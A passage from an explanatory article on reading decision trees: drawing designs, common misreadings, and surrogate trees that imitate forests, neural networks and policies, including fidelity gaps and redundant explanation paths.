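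If nothing stops it, the algorithm can go on until every leaf is pure, and the last splits may then reflect accidents of the sample. One remedy is a stopping rule. Strobl, Malley and Tutz, in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning*, mention two common ones, a minimum number of examples in a group and a minimum reduction in impurity. A rule against splitting groups of fewer than seven patients would have ended the example after its first test. CART instead grows a large tree and then prunes it, using a cost for each possible smaller version:

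cost = R + αL

Here R is the share of training examples that the tree gets wrong, L is the number of leaves, and α is the penalty per leaf. The total for the full tree for the ten patients is 0 + 3α. Without the age test, the tree would misclassify the healthy 38-year-old and the total would be 0.1 + 2α, which is lower if α is above 0.1. If α is above 0.4, removing the blood pressure test as well lowers the total further, and a single leaf remains. CART chooses the amount of pruning by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data, grows a tree on the rest, and measures the errors on the held-back part.

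### What a reader can take directly from the drawing

A complete drawing shows the variable and threshold of every test, the order of the tests, the number of training examples that reached each point, and the mix of classes among them. From the tests, a reader can work out the tree's prediction for any patient and see what would change it. For the 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 150, the prediction would be "healthy" if the blood pressure were 135 or lower, or if the patient were 45 or younger. Lowering the patient's blood pressure to 135 would therefore change the tree's prediction, but it wouldn't necessarily cure the illness.

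A leaf's mix of classes matters because the label doesn't show it. Strobl and colleagues grew a tree on made-up data about 200 adolescents to predict who intended to smoke within the next year. The first leaf contained the 89 adolescents without close friends who smoked. The tree split the rest by how often they had drunk alcohol in the past month, with 35 who had drunk at most once in the second leaf and 76 who had drunk more often in the third. About 17 percent of the first leaf, 34 percent of the second and 79 percent of the third intended to smoke. The tree predicts "no" for both of the first two leaves, although the share who intended to smoke was twice as high in the second as in the first.

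### Node-and-link diagrams and dtreeviz

The most familiar design puts each test in a box and connects it by lines to the boxes below. The Python library scikit-learn draws trees this way, with the impurity and the number of examples of each class printed in every box. Parr and Grover reviewed these drawings in *How to visualize decision trees* in 2018. They found the tree's structure well represented, but thought that the colours were hard to understand and that the printed impurity took up space without helping anyone interpret the tree. A more serious limitation is that the numbers don't show how the examples are distributed around each test's threshold.

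Their library, dtreeviz, draws this at every split. In a tree that predicts classes, each test has a histogram of the variable, with one colour per class and a black wedge at the threshold. For the ten patients, the histogram would show that nobody had a blood pressure between 130 and 140. A threshold of 132 or 138 would have divided them equally well, so nothing in the data supports treating a new patient with a blood pressure of 136 like one with 170, as the tree does. Each variable's axis has the same range throughout the drawing, so readers can easily see how repeated tests of a variable narrow its values.

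In dtreeviz, each leaf is a pie chart of its classes. Leaves get smaller and histograms get shorter as the number of examples falls. Parr and Grover tried smooth curves in place of the histograms, but abandoned them because the curves made nodes with only one or two examples appear to have a whole distribution. Stacked histograms become hard to read with more than four or five classes, and the library allows at most ten.

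dtreeviz can show the path of a single case through the tree. It marks the case's value with an orange wedge in each histogram on the path, and the case goes left if the orange wedge is to the left of the black one. Thick orange lines mark the route to the leaf. The library can also draw this path alone or describe it in words. It now works with trees from five machine-learning libraries, according to Parr, Lapusan and Grover, and offers an optional chat in which a language model answers questions about the tree. The model can make mistakes, so its answers need checking against the drawing, which comes directly from the tree.

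### Flows, treemaps and maps

*BaobabView* (van den Elzen and van Wijk, 2011) replaces the lines with streams. A stream's width is proportional to the number of examples that pass from one test to the next, and coloured bands show their classes. For the ten patients, a single-coloured stream four units wide would go left, and a stream six units wide would go right. The right stream would include a thin band for the one healthy patient, which the age test then splits off. A viewer can see where most cases go and where the classes separate without reading any numbers.

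This kind of drawing works for trees that are too large to read box by box. Van den Elzen and van Wijk used it on a tree with 154 nodes, 88 of them leaves, that predicted in which of 22 parts of the body a patient's cancer had started. Cancers of the lung, the breast, and the head and neck formed thick streams that hardly divided, which meant the tree separated them easily. The streams for the rectum and the stomach were entangled. The drawing also showed that the tree often misclassified stomach tumours as ovarian, so a prediction of "ovary" needed extra care.

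In *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025), Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues call such flow drawings the dominant approach for single trees. However, van den Elzen co-wrote both this paper and the 2011 BaobabView paper, and there is little evidence that flow drawings help people. Three experts on decision trees liked BaobabView, but the 2011 paper contains no formal user study.

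A treemap is more compact. It fills a rectangle with nested rectangles whose areas represent the number of examples. The ten patients would appear as a rectangle divided into parts of four and six, with the larger part divided again into one and five. Sondag and colleagues describe a tool, TreePOD, that gives each example its own pixel, coloured by class. A reader can compare the sizes of leaves, but has to infer the path to a leaf from how the rectangles are nested. An icicle plot also shows size, but it gives each level of the tree its own row and places each group directly below the one it came from.

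In *Interactive Visualisation of Hierarchical Quantitative Data* (Woodburn, Yang and Marriott, 2019), 12 people used a treemap and an icicle plot to explore a hierarchy of 7,548 items. They took 53 seconds on average to reach a given item in the treemap and 33 seconds in the icicle plot. Finding the smallest group that contained two given items, which is like finding the test that separates two cases in a decision tree, took 33 seconds in the treemap and 20 in the icicle plot. People compared sizes equally well with both designs. The study was small and the hierarchy wasn't a decision tree, but Woodburn and colleagues report that a 2001 comparison using fewer than 200 items also found treemaps slower and less accurate. Its participants preferred icicle plots and ordinary node-and-link diagrams. Treemaps therefore seem a poor choice for following paths.

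When a tree uses only two variables, it can also be drawn as a map. In the example, blood pressure is on the horizontal axis and age is on the vertical axis. A vertical line at 135 divides the map, and a horizontal line at 45 divides the part to its right. The three resulting areas are the leaves. If the patients are drawn as dots, the map shows that the area for younger people with high blood pressure contains only one patient. Strobl and colleagues consider such a map even better than a tree diagram for showing that the splits create nested rectangles. With more variables, a flat map can show only part of the tree.

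### Common misreadings

Blood pressure is at the top of the example tree because testing it reduced the impurity most among the ten patients. This shows that blood pressure is associated with the illness, but not that it is a cause, since the drawing would look the same if the illness raised blood pressure.

The top test need not be the best predictor once other variables are taken into account. Suppose people fall ill if they take exactly one of two drugs. Of eight patients, two take neither drug, two take only the first, two only the second, and two both. Half of those who take the first drug are ill, and so are half of those who don't, so splitting on this drug doesn't reduce the impurity. The same is true of the second drug. Any irrelevant variable that happens to correlate slightly with the illness will be chosen for the top test over either drug, even though the two drugs together determine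 who falls ill.

The search also favors variables with many distinct values. Loh explains that if two variables are both unrelated to the outcome, the search is more likely to choose the one with more distinct values, because it offers more candidate splits and so more chances that one looks good by chance. Breiman and colleagues noted this weakness in their book. Some later algorithms, such as GUIDE and CTREE, avoid it by choosing the variable with a statistical test before looking for a threshold, so it helps to know which algorithm grew a tree. Loh shows trees that seven algorithms produced from measurements of the same 150 iris flowers. The trees look different but give the same prediction for a large majority of the flowers. Small changes in the data can also change the top test, which matters when judging whether a path explains a prediction.

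A pure leaf is not necessarily reliable. The 40-year-old with high blood pressure got the prediction "healthy" from a leaf that is 100 percent pure but contains only one patient. If half of all such people were ill, a sample of one would still be healthy half the time. The leaf with five ill patients is better supported, because if the true rate were one half, all five would be ill in only one of 32 samples. Even this calculation is too favourable, because the algorithm chose the threshold to make the groups pure.

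Van den Elzen and van Wijk warn that leaves with few examples are likely to reflect peculiarities of the data or to misclassify new cases. BaobabView draws such leaves with thin streams and can move them to the side of the picture. A diagram that prints only the predicted class shows them as prominently as any other leaf.

**A variable that doesn't appear in the tree can still be relevant.** Suppose the doctor had also recorded body weight, and the four patients with the lowest blood pressure were also the four lightest. A threshold on weight would then reduce the impurity to the same 0.167. The tree needs only one of these tests, so if it uses blood pressure, weight never appears. Removing blood pressure from the data would put weight at the top and leave every group unchanged. When one variable hides another in this way, it is called masking. *Missing Data and Surrogate Splitters*, part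 of the documentation for the modelling program DTREG, gives a similar example in which weight hides height because weight is slightly better at many splits.

CART can help detect masking. For each split, it looks for tests on other variables that divide the examples in nearly the same way, and uses these "surrogate splits" when a value is missing. They are unrelated to surrogate trees, and most drawings omit them. BaobabView has a separate panel that ranks all the variables by how well they would divide a chosen group, so weight would appear there next to blood pressure. Pruning can also remove a variable from the tree, as it would remove age in the example if the penalty per leaf were more than 0.1.

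**A variable affects the tree's prediction only in the branch where it appears.** The example tree tests age only in patients with high blood pressure. All four patients with low blood pressure were healthy, so no further test could have made their group purer, but four patients are too few to show that age is harmless for people with low blood pressure.

Larger samples don't remove this problem. Strobl and colleagues point out that even if a variable has the same effect in two branches, random variation makes the algorithm very unlikely to choose that variable and exactly the same threshold in both. Trees therefore tend to look as though the effect of one variable depends on another, even when it doesn't.

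### How large can a readable tree be?

The experiments so far have not established a number of levels or leaves at which people stop understanding a tree. The most detailed one is by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*. They tested 69 people, mostly data-mining researchers and computing students, on trees that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. Seventeen of the participants did only the first of the four main tasks:

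- Classifying an animal with the tree took about 18 seconds, and 98 percent of the answers were correct.
- Working out which of the animal's properties would have to change for it to end up in another class took 27 seconds, with 88 percent correct.
- Checking whether the tree agreed with a statement about animals took 16 seconds, with 96 percent correct.
- Finding an unusual property within a class, such as birds that don't fly, took 26 seconds, with only 73 percent correct.

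People could nearly always follow a path, but they had more trouble learning something new about the data from the tree as a whole. Experience helped most with the last task, where experts were right 89 percent of the time and students 64 percent.

The depth of the leaf that people had to reach to answer a question had the strongest influence on speed and difficulty. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, mainly on harder questions. But when people rated whole trees, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating across 11 trees, compared with 0.57 for depth. On average, people rated none of the trees as difficult, so the study did not include trees large enough to be unreadable. Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their results to much larger trees.

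The style of the drawing mattered about as much as the size of the tree. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants preferred a coloured diagram to a plain-text version by 2.3 points on average, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.9 points. They preferred meaningful names for variables and classes by 1.5 points. They may have preferred the coloured design partly because they had just used it in the four main tasks.

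There is little direct evidence about trees with more than a dozen leaves, but screen space limits what a drawing can show. A tree with two branches at each test can have 32 leaves after 5 levels and 1,024 after 10. On a screen 2,560 pixels wide, 1,024 leaves side by side get two and a half pixels each, which is too narrow for labels. Flow drawings can still show the main streams at this size, but not the individual tests. dtreeviz has a simplified mode for larger trees that omits the histograms but keeps the information about the leaves.

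Growing a smaller tree often helps more than improving the drawing. Van den Elzen and van Wijk built one by hand in BaobabView, with some automatic help, to classify small patches of outdoor photographs. It had 29 nodes, used 6 of the 19 variables, and was right 93.2 percent of the time on new data. A standard algorithm produced a tree with 75 nodes and 12 variables that was right 94.5 percent of the time. *Comprehensive decision tree models in bioinformatics* reports that trees restricted to a fixed drawing area classified as well as the usually more complex trees that the same kind of algorithm grew with default settings. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* instead describes selecting trees with a model trained on experimental results to predict how well people would understand them. When researchers selected trees this way for data on Crohn's disease, people understood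 the trees better and classified cases more accurately.

When a large tree is unavoidable, its size matters much less to a reader who needs to follow only one prediction. In a tree with ten levels of tests and 1,024 leaves, each prediction takes a path of only ten tests, and dtreeviz can draw only that path. Understanding how the tree makes all its predictions still requires reading all 1,024 paths.

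## What can be drawn when the model is a forest or a neural network?

A forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree is readable, but nobody can take in that many drawings. A neural network has no readable tests to draw. For either model, people can draw a summary, which leaves part of the model out, or build a single tree that gives similar answers and draw that.

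### Why one tree is a poor guide to its forest

A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each grown on its own random sample of the training examples, with only a random selection of the variables available at each split. Fitzpatrick and Mengersen (2017), in *A network flow approach to visualising the roles of covariates*, grew 500 trees this way to recognize six types of ground cover in satellite images. Only 8 of the 36 variables were available at each split, so even a variable that beat all the others would be used for the first test in only about 22 percent of the trees. The variable that contributed most to this forest's accuracy was hardly ever used for the first test, but it was the most common choice for the third test on a path.

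A single tree can also make a different prediction from its forest. If 260 trees predict that a patient is ill and 240 predict that the patient is healthy, the forest predicts illness, but a tree picked at random has a 48 percent chance of predicting the opposite. Even the 260 trees that predict illness may each do so by a different path.

In a boosted forest, the algorithm grows the trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the sum of the earlier trees' predictions. Suppose the forest predicts how long patients stay in hospital, and one patient stayed for 9 days. The first tree predicts 6 days, which leaves an error of 3. The second tree, which has learned to predict such errors, adds 2, and the third adds 0.5, for a total of 8.5 days. The 0.5 in the third tree's leaf only adjusts the earlier total, so it doesn't predict the length of stay by itself.

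AdaBoost, an early boosting method, makes later trees concentrate on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. As Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2022), in *VisRuler*, explain, it also gives each tree's vote a weight:

α = ln((1 − e) / e)

Here e is the share of examples the tree misclassifies. If the first tree misclassifies two of ten patients, e is 0.2 and its vote has weight 1.39. In the standard version, AdaBoost then multiplies the importance of those two patients by four, so together they count as much as the other eight when the algorithm grows the next tree. Anyone who saw only that tree would get a distorted idea of the data.

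### Pictures of a whole forest

One way to reduce the number of drawings is to group similar trees. The 2025 system by Sondag and colleagues treats each path in a tree as a rule, which consists of a range of values for every variable and a predicted class. For one variable, the distance between two rules is

d = 1 − (length of the overlap) / (length of the longer range)

Suppose that blood pressure ranges from 100 to 180 in the data, and age from 30 to 80. One rule predicts "ill" for blood pressures above 135 and ages above 45, and another predicts "ill" for blood pressures above 144 at any age. The blood pressure ranges are 45 and 36 long and overlap by 36, so their distance is 1 − 36/45 = 0.2. The age ranges are 35 and 50 long and overlap by 35, so their distance is 1 − 35/50 = 0.3. The distance between the rules is the average of the two, 0.25.

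To compare two trees, the system matches each rule in one tree with the closest rule in the other that predicts the same class, then averages the distances between the matched rules. The order of the tests doesn't matter. The system then groups the trees, shows them on a map, and represents each group by the tree with the smallest total distance to the others. Two other plots show which variables a group's trees test at each level and which ranges of values their rules use.

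Sondag and colleagues tried this on a dataset with six types of glass and nine measurements, using a forest that was right 84 percent of the time. In two groups of trees, the top test was always on barium, and many of these trees classified some samples perfectly after only a few tests. In another group, magnesium and sodium were also common at the top, and the rules were more complicated. These differences may have little to do with glass, because a random forest considers only some of the variables at each split. Barium may be missing from the top of a tree just because it wasn't among the options.

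A representative tree hides the differences within its group. The distance measure also ignores how many examples follow each rule, so branches that almost no examples reach can increase the distance between two trees. Sondag and colleagues acknowledge that the system lacks a good way to trace how the forest handles a particular case.

Two experts tested the system. Both could identify the most important variables, the forest's overall performance and the class it misclassified most. They were less sure what caused the misclassifications, and the less experienced one couldn't judge how well the groups represented the forest. They rated the system's usability at 70 and 82.5 out of 100, where 68 is average, but usability ratings aren't evidence that they understood the forest correctly.

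VisRuler shows individual rules, each a path through a tree, instead of whole trees. It trains ten random forests and ten AdaBoost models, and the user keeps the ones that perform well. The tool then draws every rule as a dot on a map, with similar rules close together. Larger dots stand for rules that cover more training examples, and more opaque dots for purer rules. The user can hide rules that cover few examples or are too mixed, and inspect the value ranges of the rest.

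Chatzimparmpas and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary bank manager and a real dataset of 1,000 loan applications. Hiding the rules that covered fewer than 20 customers removed 1,928 rules. The remaining rules linked small loans and short repayment periods to acceptance. For one new applicant, two fairly pure rules contradicted each other. The bank had accepted 12 similar past applications and rejected 8. The random forests favoured acceptance, while the AdaBoost models favoured rejection. The manager could see that the case was borderline, which a single path would not have shown.

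However, the rules that such a filter removes may decide unusual cases. Every case follows one path in each tree, so a prediction by 500 trees involves 500 rules, and showing only a few pure ones can make a close vote look clear. The map also doesn't show the weights of the AdaBoost trees' votes. In a study with 12 people, 9 to 12 of them answered each of five multiple-choice questions correctly. The questions mostly required reading the display, so the study doesn't show whether people could predict a forest's output.

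Fitzpatrick and Mengersen summarize the roles of variables across all 500 of their trees. They follow every path and draw its first five tests as streams between columns of blocks, with one column per test. A block's height shows how many paths test a given variable at that position, and a stream's width shows how often one variable follows another. The picture leaves out the thresholds and the predictions, so a reader can see which variables the trees tend to test together, but not which values lead to which type of ground cover. Every path counts equally, whether one pixel follows it or hundreds do.

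Simpler summaries discard the order too. A bar chart can rank variables by how much accuracy falls when their values are shuffled, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one variable. Averages can hide strong effects, as in the earlier example of the two drugs, where the partial dependence plot for either drug would be flat.

### One tree with exactly the same answers

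A forest's prediction can change only at a threshold that one of its trees uses. These thresholds divide the possible inputs into boxes, and the forest's prediction is the same everywhere inside a box. A large enough single tree can therefore reproduce the forest exactly.

A single tree that makes the same predictions as a forest may have to be very large. Suppose a forest has eleven trees, each testing a different yes-or-no variable, and predicts by majority vote. The forest has 22 leaves. The single tree has to keep testing variables until six votes agree, and it needs 924 leaves to cover all the ways this can happen.

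In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) developed an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree that reproduces a forest's predictions exactly. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, so they used small forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. Across six datasets, the forests had 51 leaves on average, and the shallowest exact trees had 567. For a breast cancer dataset, the forest had 61 leaves and the exact tree had 2,279. For another dataset, the forest had 43 and the exact tree had only 20, so a forest can be more complicated than its predictions require.

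Many of the extra leaves cover combinations of values that don't occur in the training data, and some of these are impossible, such as pregnant men. When Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had training examples on only one side, the average number of leaves fell to 33 and accuracy fell from 80.4 to 80.3 percent. But the smaller tree is no longer guaranteed to give the same answer as the forest for a new patient whose combination of values is absent from the training data.

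### Surrogate trees

A neural network has no list of thresholds to start from, so researchers usually settle for a surrogate tree that matches it approximately:

1. Collect inputs, either from the training data or by generating new ones.
2. Run the network on them and record its outputs.
3. Grow a tree on these inputs, using the network's outputs as the labels in place of the true answers.
4. Run both models on inputs that played no part in growing the tree, and compute the share on which they agree.

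That share is the tree's fidelity. An example in *ReasonX* (2026) carries out steps 2 and 3 in three lines of code with standard software. The procedure also works for forests and any other model that people can query.

Fidelity is different from accuracy. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and is right 90 percent of the time, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95 percent of cases. The surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 85 percent, if it disagrees only where the network is right, to 95 percent, if it disagrees only where the network is wrong.

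Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced the best-known method, TREPAN, in 1996. An ordinary tree runs short of examples in its lower branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests on a path and asking the network to label them, so that it has at least 1,000 examples for each split. To decide where to add the next split, it estimates for each leaf

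score = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. If 40 percent of inputs reach one leaf and the tree agrees with the network on 90 percent of them, the score is 0.04. A leaf with 10 percent of the inputs and a fidelity of 50 percent has a score of 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first. Its tests can combine several conditions, for example by asking whether at least two out of three are true. In the experiments, Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests.

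Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a tree whose tests look at the whole input at once. At each test, the probability of going right is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w · x + b)))

where x is the input, w and b are learned, and a larger β makes the decision sharper. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf, and the prediction comes from the most probable leaf. Training adjusts all the tests together by following the gradient. The training targets mix the true labels with the network's probabilities, which contain extra information, such as how much a particular 3 resembles an 8.

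For images, the weights w can be displayed as a picture, much like those of a first-layer neuron. In a tree for handwritten digits, one test near the bottom separated 3 from 8. Its picture showed the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8.

The table compares the networks with trees that imitate them and with trees trained directly on the data. All figures are percentages on test data. The first four rows come from Craven and Shavlik, and the last three from Frosst and Hinton.

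| Task | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the imitating tree | Accuracy of a tree trained directly | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.21 | 96.76 | 94.45 | – |
| Connect Four | – | 80.60 | 78.63 | – |
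| Capital letters | 95.9 | 81.0 | 78.0 | – |

The imitating tree was more accurate than the directly trained one on every task. On the heart data, a directly trained tree with the same kind of combined tests as TREPAN reached only 74.6 percent accuracy, so the tests don't explain TREPAN's whole advantage, and the network's labels evidently helped.

The trees are less impressive as explanations of the networks. The tree for DNA promoters matched the true answers more often (87.6 percent) than it matched the network it was meant to describe (85.7 percent). Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but for capital letters the tree's accuracy differed by 14.9 percentage points from that of the group of networks it imitated, so the two must have disagreed on at least that share of cases.

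Frosst and Hinton proposed using the tree in place of the network. This avoids the problem of fidelity, because the drawing then shows the model that makes the predictions. But the tree was less accurate, making about four times as many mistakes as the network on handwritten digits.

### Trees that imitate a policy

Researchers also build surrogate trees for policies, which are models that choose actions in a game or for a robot. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, used trees of up to 1,024 leaves to imitate networks. In CartPole, a simple balancing task, the tree scored 488 points and the network 500. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. In a moon-landing game, the tree outperformed its network, scoring 233 points to the network's 149. The higher score makes the tree a good replacement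 but suggests that it doesn't behave like the network. *SPOT* (2025) argues that the best readable policy may differ from what the best complex policy does, so people who only want a good tree may do better by optimizing one directly.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) describes decision trees that imitate networks steering a group of simulated drones. Trees limited to 15 levels reached a fidelity of 97.9 percent, but each had about 1,800 tests. With a limit of 10 levels, fidelity was 91.2 percent. Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking a large tree by eye by extracting branches of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

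The high fidelity also depended on 50 variables that the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Fidelity was 78.2 percent with only the drones' raw observations. Readable variables make a better drawing, but the network may not compute anything that corresponds to them.

### Where the disagreements fall

A surrogate with a fidelity of 95 percent on 10,000 cases gives a different answer from the model in 500 of them, and these may include most of the cases that matter. Suppose a network examines 10,000 patients and marks 300 as urgent. A surrogate that never predicts "urgent" would have a fidelity of 97 percent. Another surrogate might miss 250 of the 300 urgent patients and wrongly mark 250 others, which gives a fidelity of 95 percent. The network marks only 50 of the 300 patients that this second surrogate marks as urgent, so a drawing of the surrogate would mislead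 someone trying to learn what the network treats as urgent.

TREPAN's way of choosing splits makes this more likely. If 1 percent of inputs reach a leaf and the tree is wrong about all of them, the leaf's score is only 0.01, so TREPAN first splits common leaves with lower error rates. With a limit of 15 tests, it may never split the rare ones.

Disagreements also tend to occur where the original model is close to changing its answer. *AtomEx* (2026) reports this for scorecards (another kind of surrogate) that imitate an image classifier. The scorecards agreed with the classifier on 99 to 100 percent of the images it clearly rejected, and these easy cases were the main reason average agreement was high. They agreed on only 51 to 80 percent of the images it narrowly rejected, although there were just 18 of those. Most of the images the scorecards wrongly accepted as beagles showed closely related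 classes.

A surrogate can match the model less closely for some groups of people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested surrogates on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. For disadvantaged groups, fidelity was up to 21 percent lower than the average. Reporting fidelity separately for each group and each predicted class would reveal such gaps.

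In the drone study, 68 percent of the disagreements between the trees and the networks occurred in crowded areas, and only 7 percent occurred when another drone was close enough that a collision was likely. The trees' estimates of three safety measures were within 0.6 percentage points of the networks' results in simulation, but the trees underestimated how often the drones would capture all their targets (43.8 percent instead of 48.2). If the disagreements were spread evenly, a drone's tree would choose a different move from its network about four times in a run of 200 steps, and each different move can change the moves that follow.

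A surrogate can also match a network's predictions closely on average without reproducing the accuracy the network gains over simpler models, which is what makes the network worth explaining. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found this in networks that predict numbers. In several cases, the surrogate predicted worse than a simple linear model trained directly on the data.

### Why matching outputs are not matching steps

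Even a surrogate tree with perfect fidelity on the test data may use different inputs from the network. In the earlier masking example, weight and blood pressure divided the patients in the same way. If the network relied on weight and its surrogate on blood pressure, they would agree on every patient. But if a patient lost weight and their blood pressure stayed the same, the network's answer might change while the tree's would not.

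TREPAN can sometimes expose this difference because it generates each variable's value separately. It will produce heavy patients with low blood pressure, and the network's predictions for them show which variable matters. The procedure also produces impossible patients, and the tree may include unneeded tests to classify them.

A tree that matched a model on every possible input would correctly predict the effects of all such changes, but it could still reach its answers differently. Vidal and colleagues, for example, build a single tree that gives the same answers as a forest. The forest runs all its trees and counts their votes, while the single tree follows one path. In one of their examples, the top test of the single tree isn't the top test of any tree in the forest. Frosst and Hinton likewise describe their soft tree as working "in a completely different way" from the network.

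Evidence about the steps a network takes has to come from inside the network. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proposes an algorithm that builds a tree using the network's internal structure as well as its outputs. The algorithm assumes that the network's activations already represent the partial paths of such a tree. Researchers would have to test this assumption on a real network, for example by changing the activations that supposedly represent a path and checking whether the output changes as the tree predicts.

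## Does the path through a tree give the reasons for its prediction?

When a decision tree makes the predictions itself, the path is the actual calculation, so there is no need to measure its fidelity to the model. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, state the logical guarantee that every input that satisfies all the tests on a path gets the prediction at the end of it. They also quote Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, who gave trees an "A+" for interpretability.

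But a complete record of a calculation can still be a poor explanation. Some of the tests may have made no difference to the prediction, and slightly different training data might have produced a tree with other tests.

### Tests that make no difference

The tree for the ten patients predicts illness only for people over 45 with a blood pressure above 135. For a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 150, it tests blood pressure, then age, and predicts "healthy". Only the age matters here, because the tree predicts "healthy" for everyone aged 45 or younger, whatever their blood pressure. Someone who reads the path as a list of reasons might think that high blood pressure contributed to the healthy prediction.

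A minimal sufficient explanation leaves out such tests. It is a set E of conditions that the input satisfies, such that

for every possible input x: if x satisfies all conditions in E, then f(x) = c

where f is the model and c is its prediction. The set must also be minimal, so that removing any condition would break the guarantee. For the 40-year-old, "age 45 or younger" is such an explanation.

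Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if it tests a variable that a sufficient explanation can leave out. They prove that a path can be longer than necessary by any factor. Suppose an alarm must sound if at least one of 20 sensors detects smoke. Whichever sensor a tree tests first, a positive result means the alarm must sound, and a negative one leaves the same problem with 19 sensors. Every tree that gets all the answers right is therefore a chain of 20 tests. If only the last sensor in the chain detects smoke, the path contains all 20 tests, although the last one is a sufficient explanation by itself. Of the tree's 21 paths, 19 are redundant, and no learning algorithm can avoid this without getting some answers wrong.

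Redundancy is also common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two tools. The first was from Interpretable AI, a company that specializes in readable trees, and its trees were limited to six levels. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in these trees were redundant, and the redundant paths covered 20.1 percent of all possible inputs. For ITI, an older tool, the figures were 46.9 percent and 37.7 percent. The coverage figures count every combination of values equally, including combinations that never occur, so they don't measure how many real cases are affected.

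Izza and colleagues also examined 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and found redundant paths in all of them. In the first figure of the 1984 book that introduced CART, two of the four paths are redundant. Eight of the 24 trees have three leaves, like the ten-patient tree, and each of these has one redundant path. The 24 trees aren't a random sample, but it is striking that so many authors chose trees with redundant paths to show how readable trees are.

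Even small trees can have paths with redundant tests. Some algorithms find an optimal sparse tree, which has the best balance between few errors and few leaves. In four such trees from earlier papers, between 55 and 75 percent of the paths had redundant tests. One path tested five variables when two were enough. These algorithms minimize the number of leaves, which doesn't necessarily keep each explanation short.

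Removing the redundancy is easy, however:

1. Take the variables that the path tests, and tentatively drop one of them.
2. Check whether an input that satisfies the remaining conditions could follow any path to a different prediction.
3. If it could, put the variable back. If not, leave it out.
4. Continue with the next variable until none are left to try.

In the ten-patient tree, only one path leads to "ill", and it requires an age above 45. The 40-year-old's age rules out that path whatever the blood pressure is, so blood pressure isn't needed to explain the prediction. Without the age, the path to "ill" becomes possible, so the age is needed. Izza and colleagues' check of a whole tree for redundancy took 0.06 seconds on average for the first tool and 0.29 seconds for ITI.

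In deep trees, an explanation can be much shorter than the path. For a dataset on thyroid disease, a path of length 40 was reduced to an explanation with five or six variables. Part of this reduction may come from repeated tests, because ITI's trees often test a variable several times along a path, while an explanation lists it only once.

A path may have more than one shorter explanation, and the order in which the algorithm tries to drop variables can affect which ones remain. One path of length ten had 39 minimal explanations, with two to four variables each. Someone who receives just one of these may wrongly believe that the other variables are irrelevant.

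A path can also leave out another sufficient reason for the prediction. A 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 gets the prediction "healthy" after a single test, on blood pressure. This path isn't redundant, but the patient's age would also have been enough. If the patient's blood pressure rose to 150, the tree would test age and still predict "healthy", but a reader who sees only the path might expect the prediction to change. To find such alternatives, the search has to consider variables that the path doesn't test.

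Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, calls it a myth that trees are interpretable by nature. The argument depends on explicitly equating interpretability with short explanations that contain nothing unnecessary, a standard many trees fail. But a redundant path is still correct, since everyone who satisfies its tests gets its prediction. It also shows which tests the model ran. A clinic that follows the ten-patient tree has to measure the 40-year-old's blood pressure before it considers age, and someone who wants to know why the clinic took that measurement needs the full path. The minimal explanation is more useful to a patient who wants to know what the prediction depended on.

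### How a small change in the data changes the path

The ten-patient tree tests blood pressure first because this leaves an average impurity of 0.167, compared with 0.286 for the best test on age. If the doctor had seen a healthy 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 160 instead of the healthy 61-year-old with a blood pressure of 118, only one of the ten records would be different, but the two figures would be reversed. The algorithm would then test age first, with a threshold of 47.5, and test blood pressure only in the older patients.

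All later splits depend on the groups that the first split creates, so a change at the top can alter the whole tree. In this example, the paths change much more than the predictions. Both trees predict illness only for older patients with high blood pressure, and they disagree only about patients with high blood pressure aged between 45 and 47.5. For a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120, both trees predict "healthy", but one path contains only a test on blood pressure and the other only a test on age.

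Such instability comes partly from the greedy search, which never reconsiders the first split, but even a perfect search has the problem. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) used 1,417 survey records to predict whether people would accept a coupon for an expensive restaurant. They scored each tree by the share of records it misclassified plus a penalty for each leaf, as in CART's pruning cost, so lower scores are better. When they removed 1 percent of the records and searched again, the best tree could change, although trees that had scored well on all the records usually still scored well.

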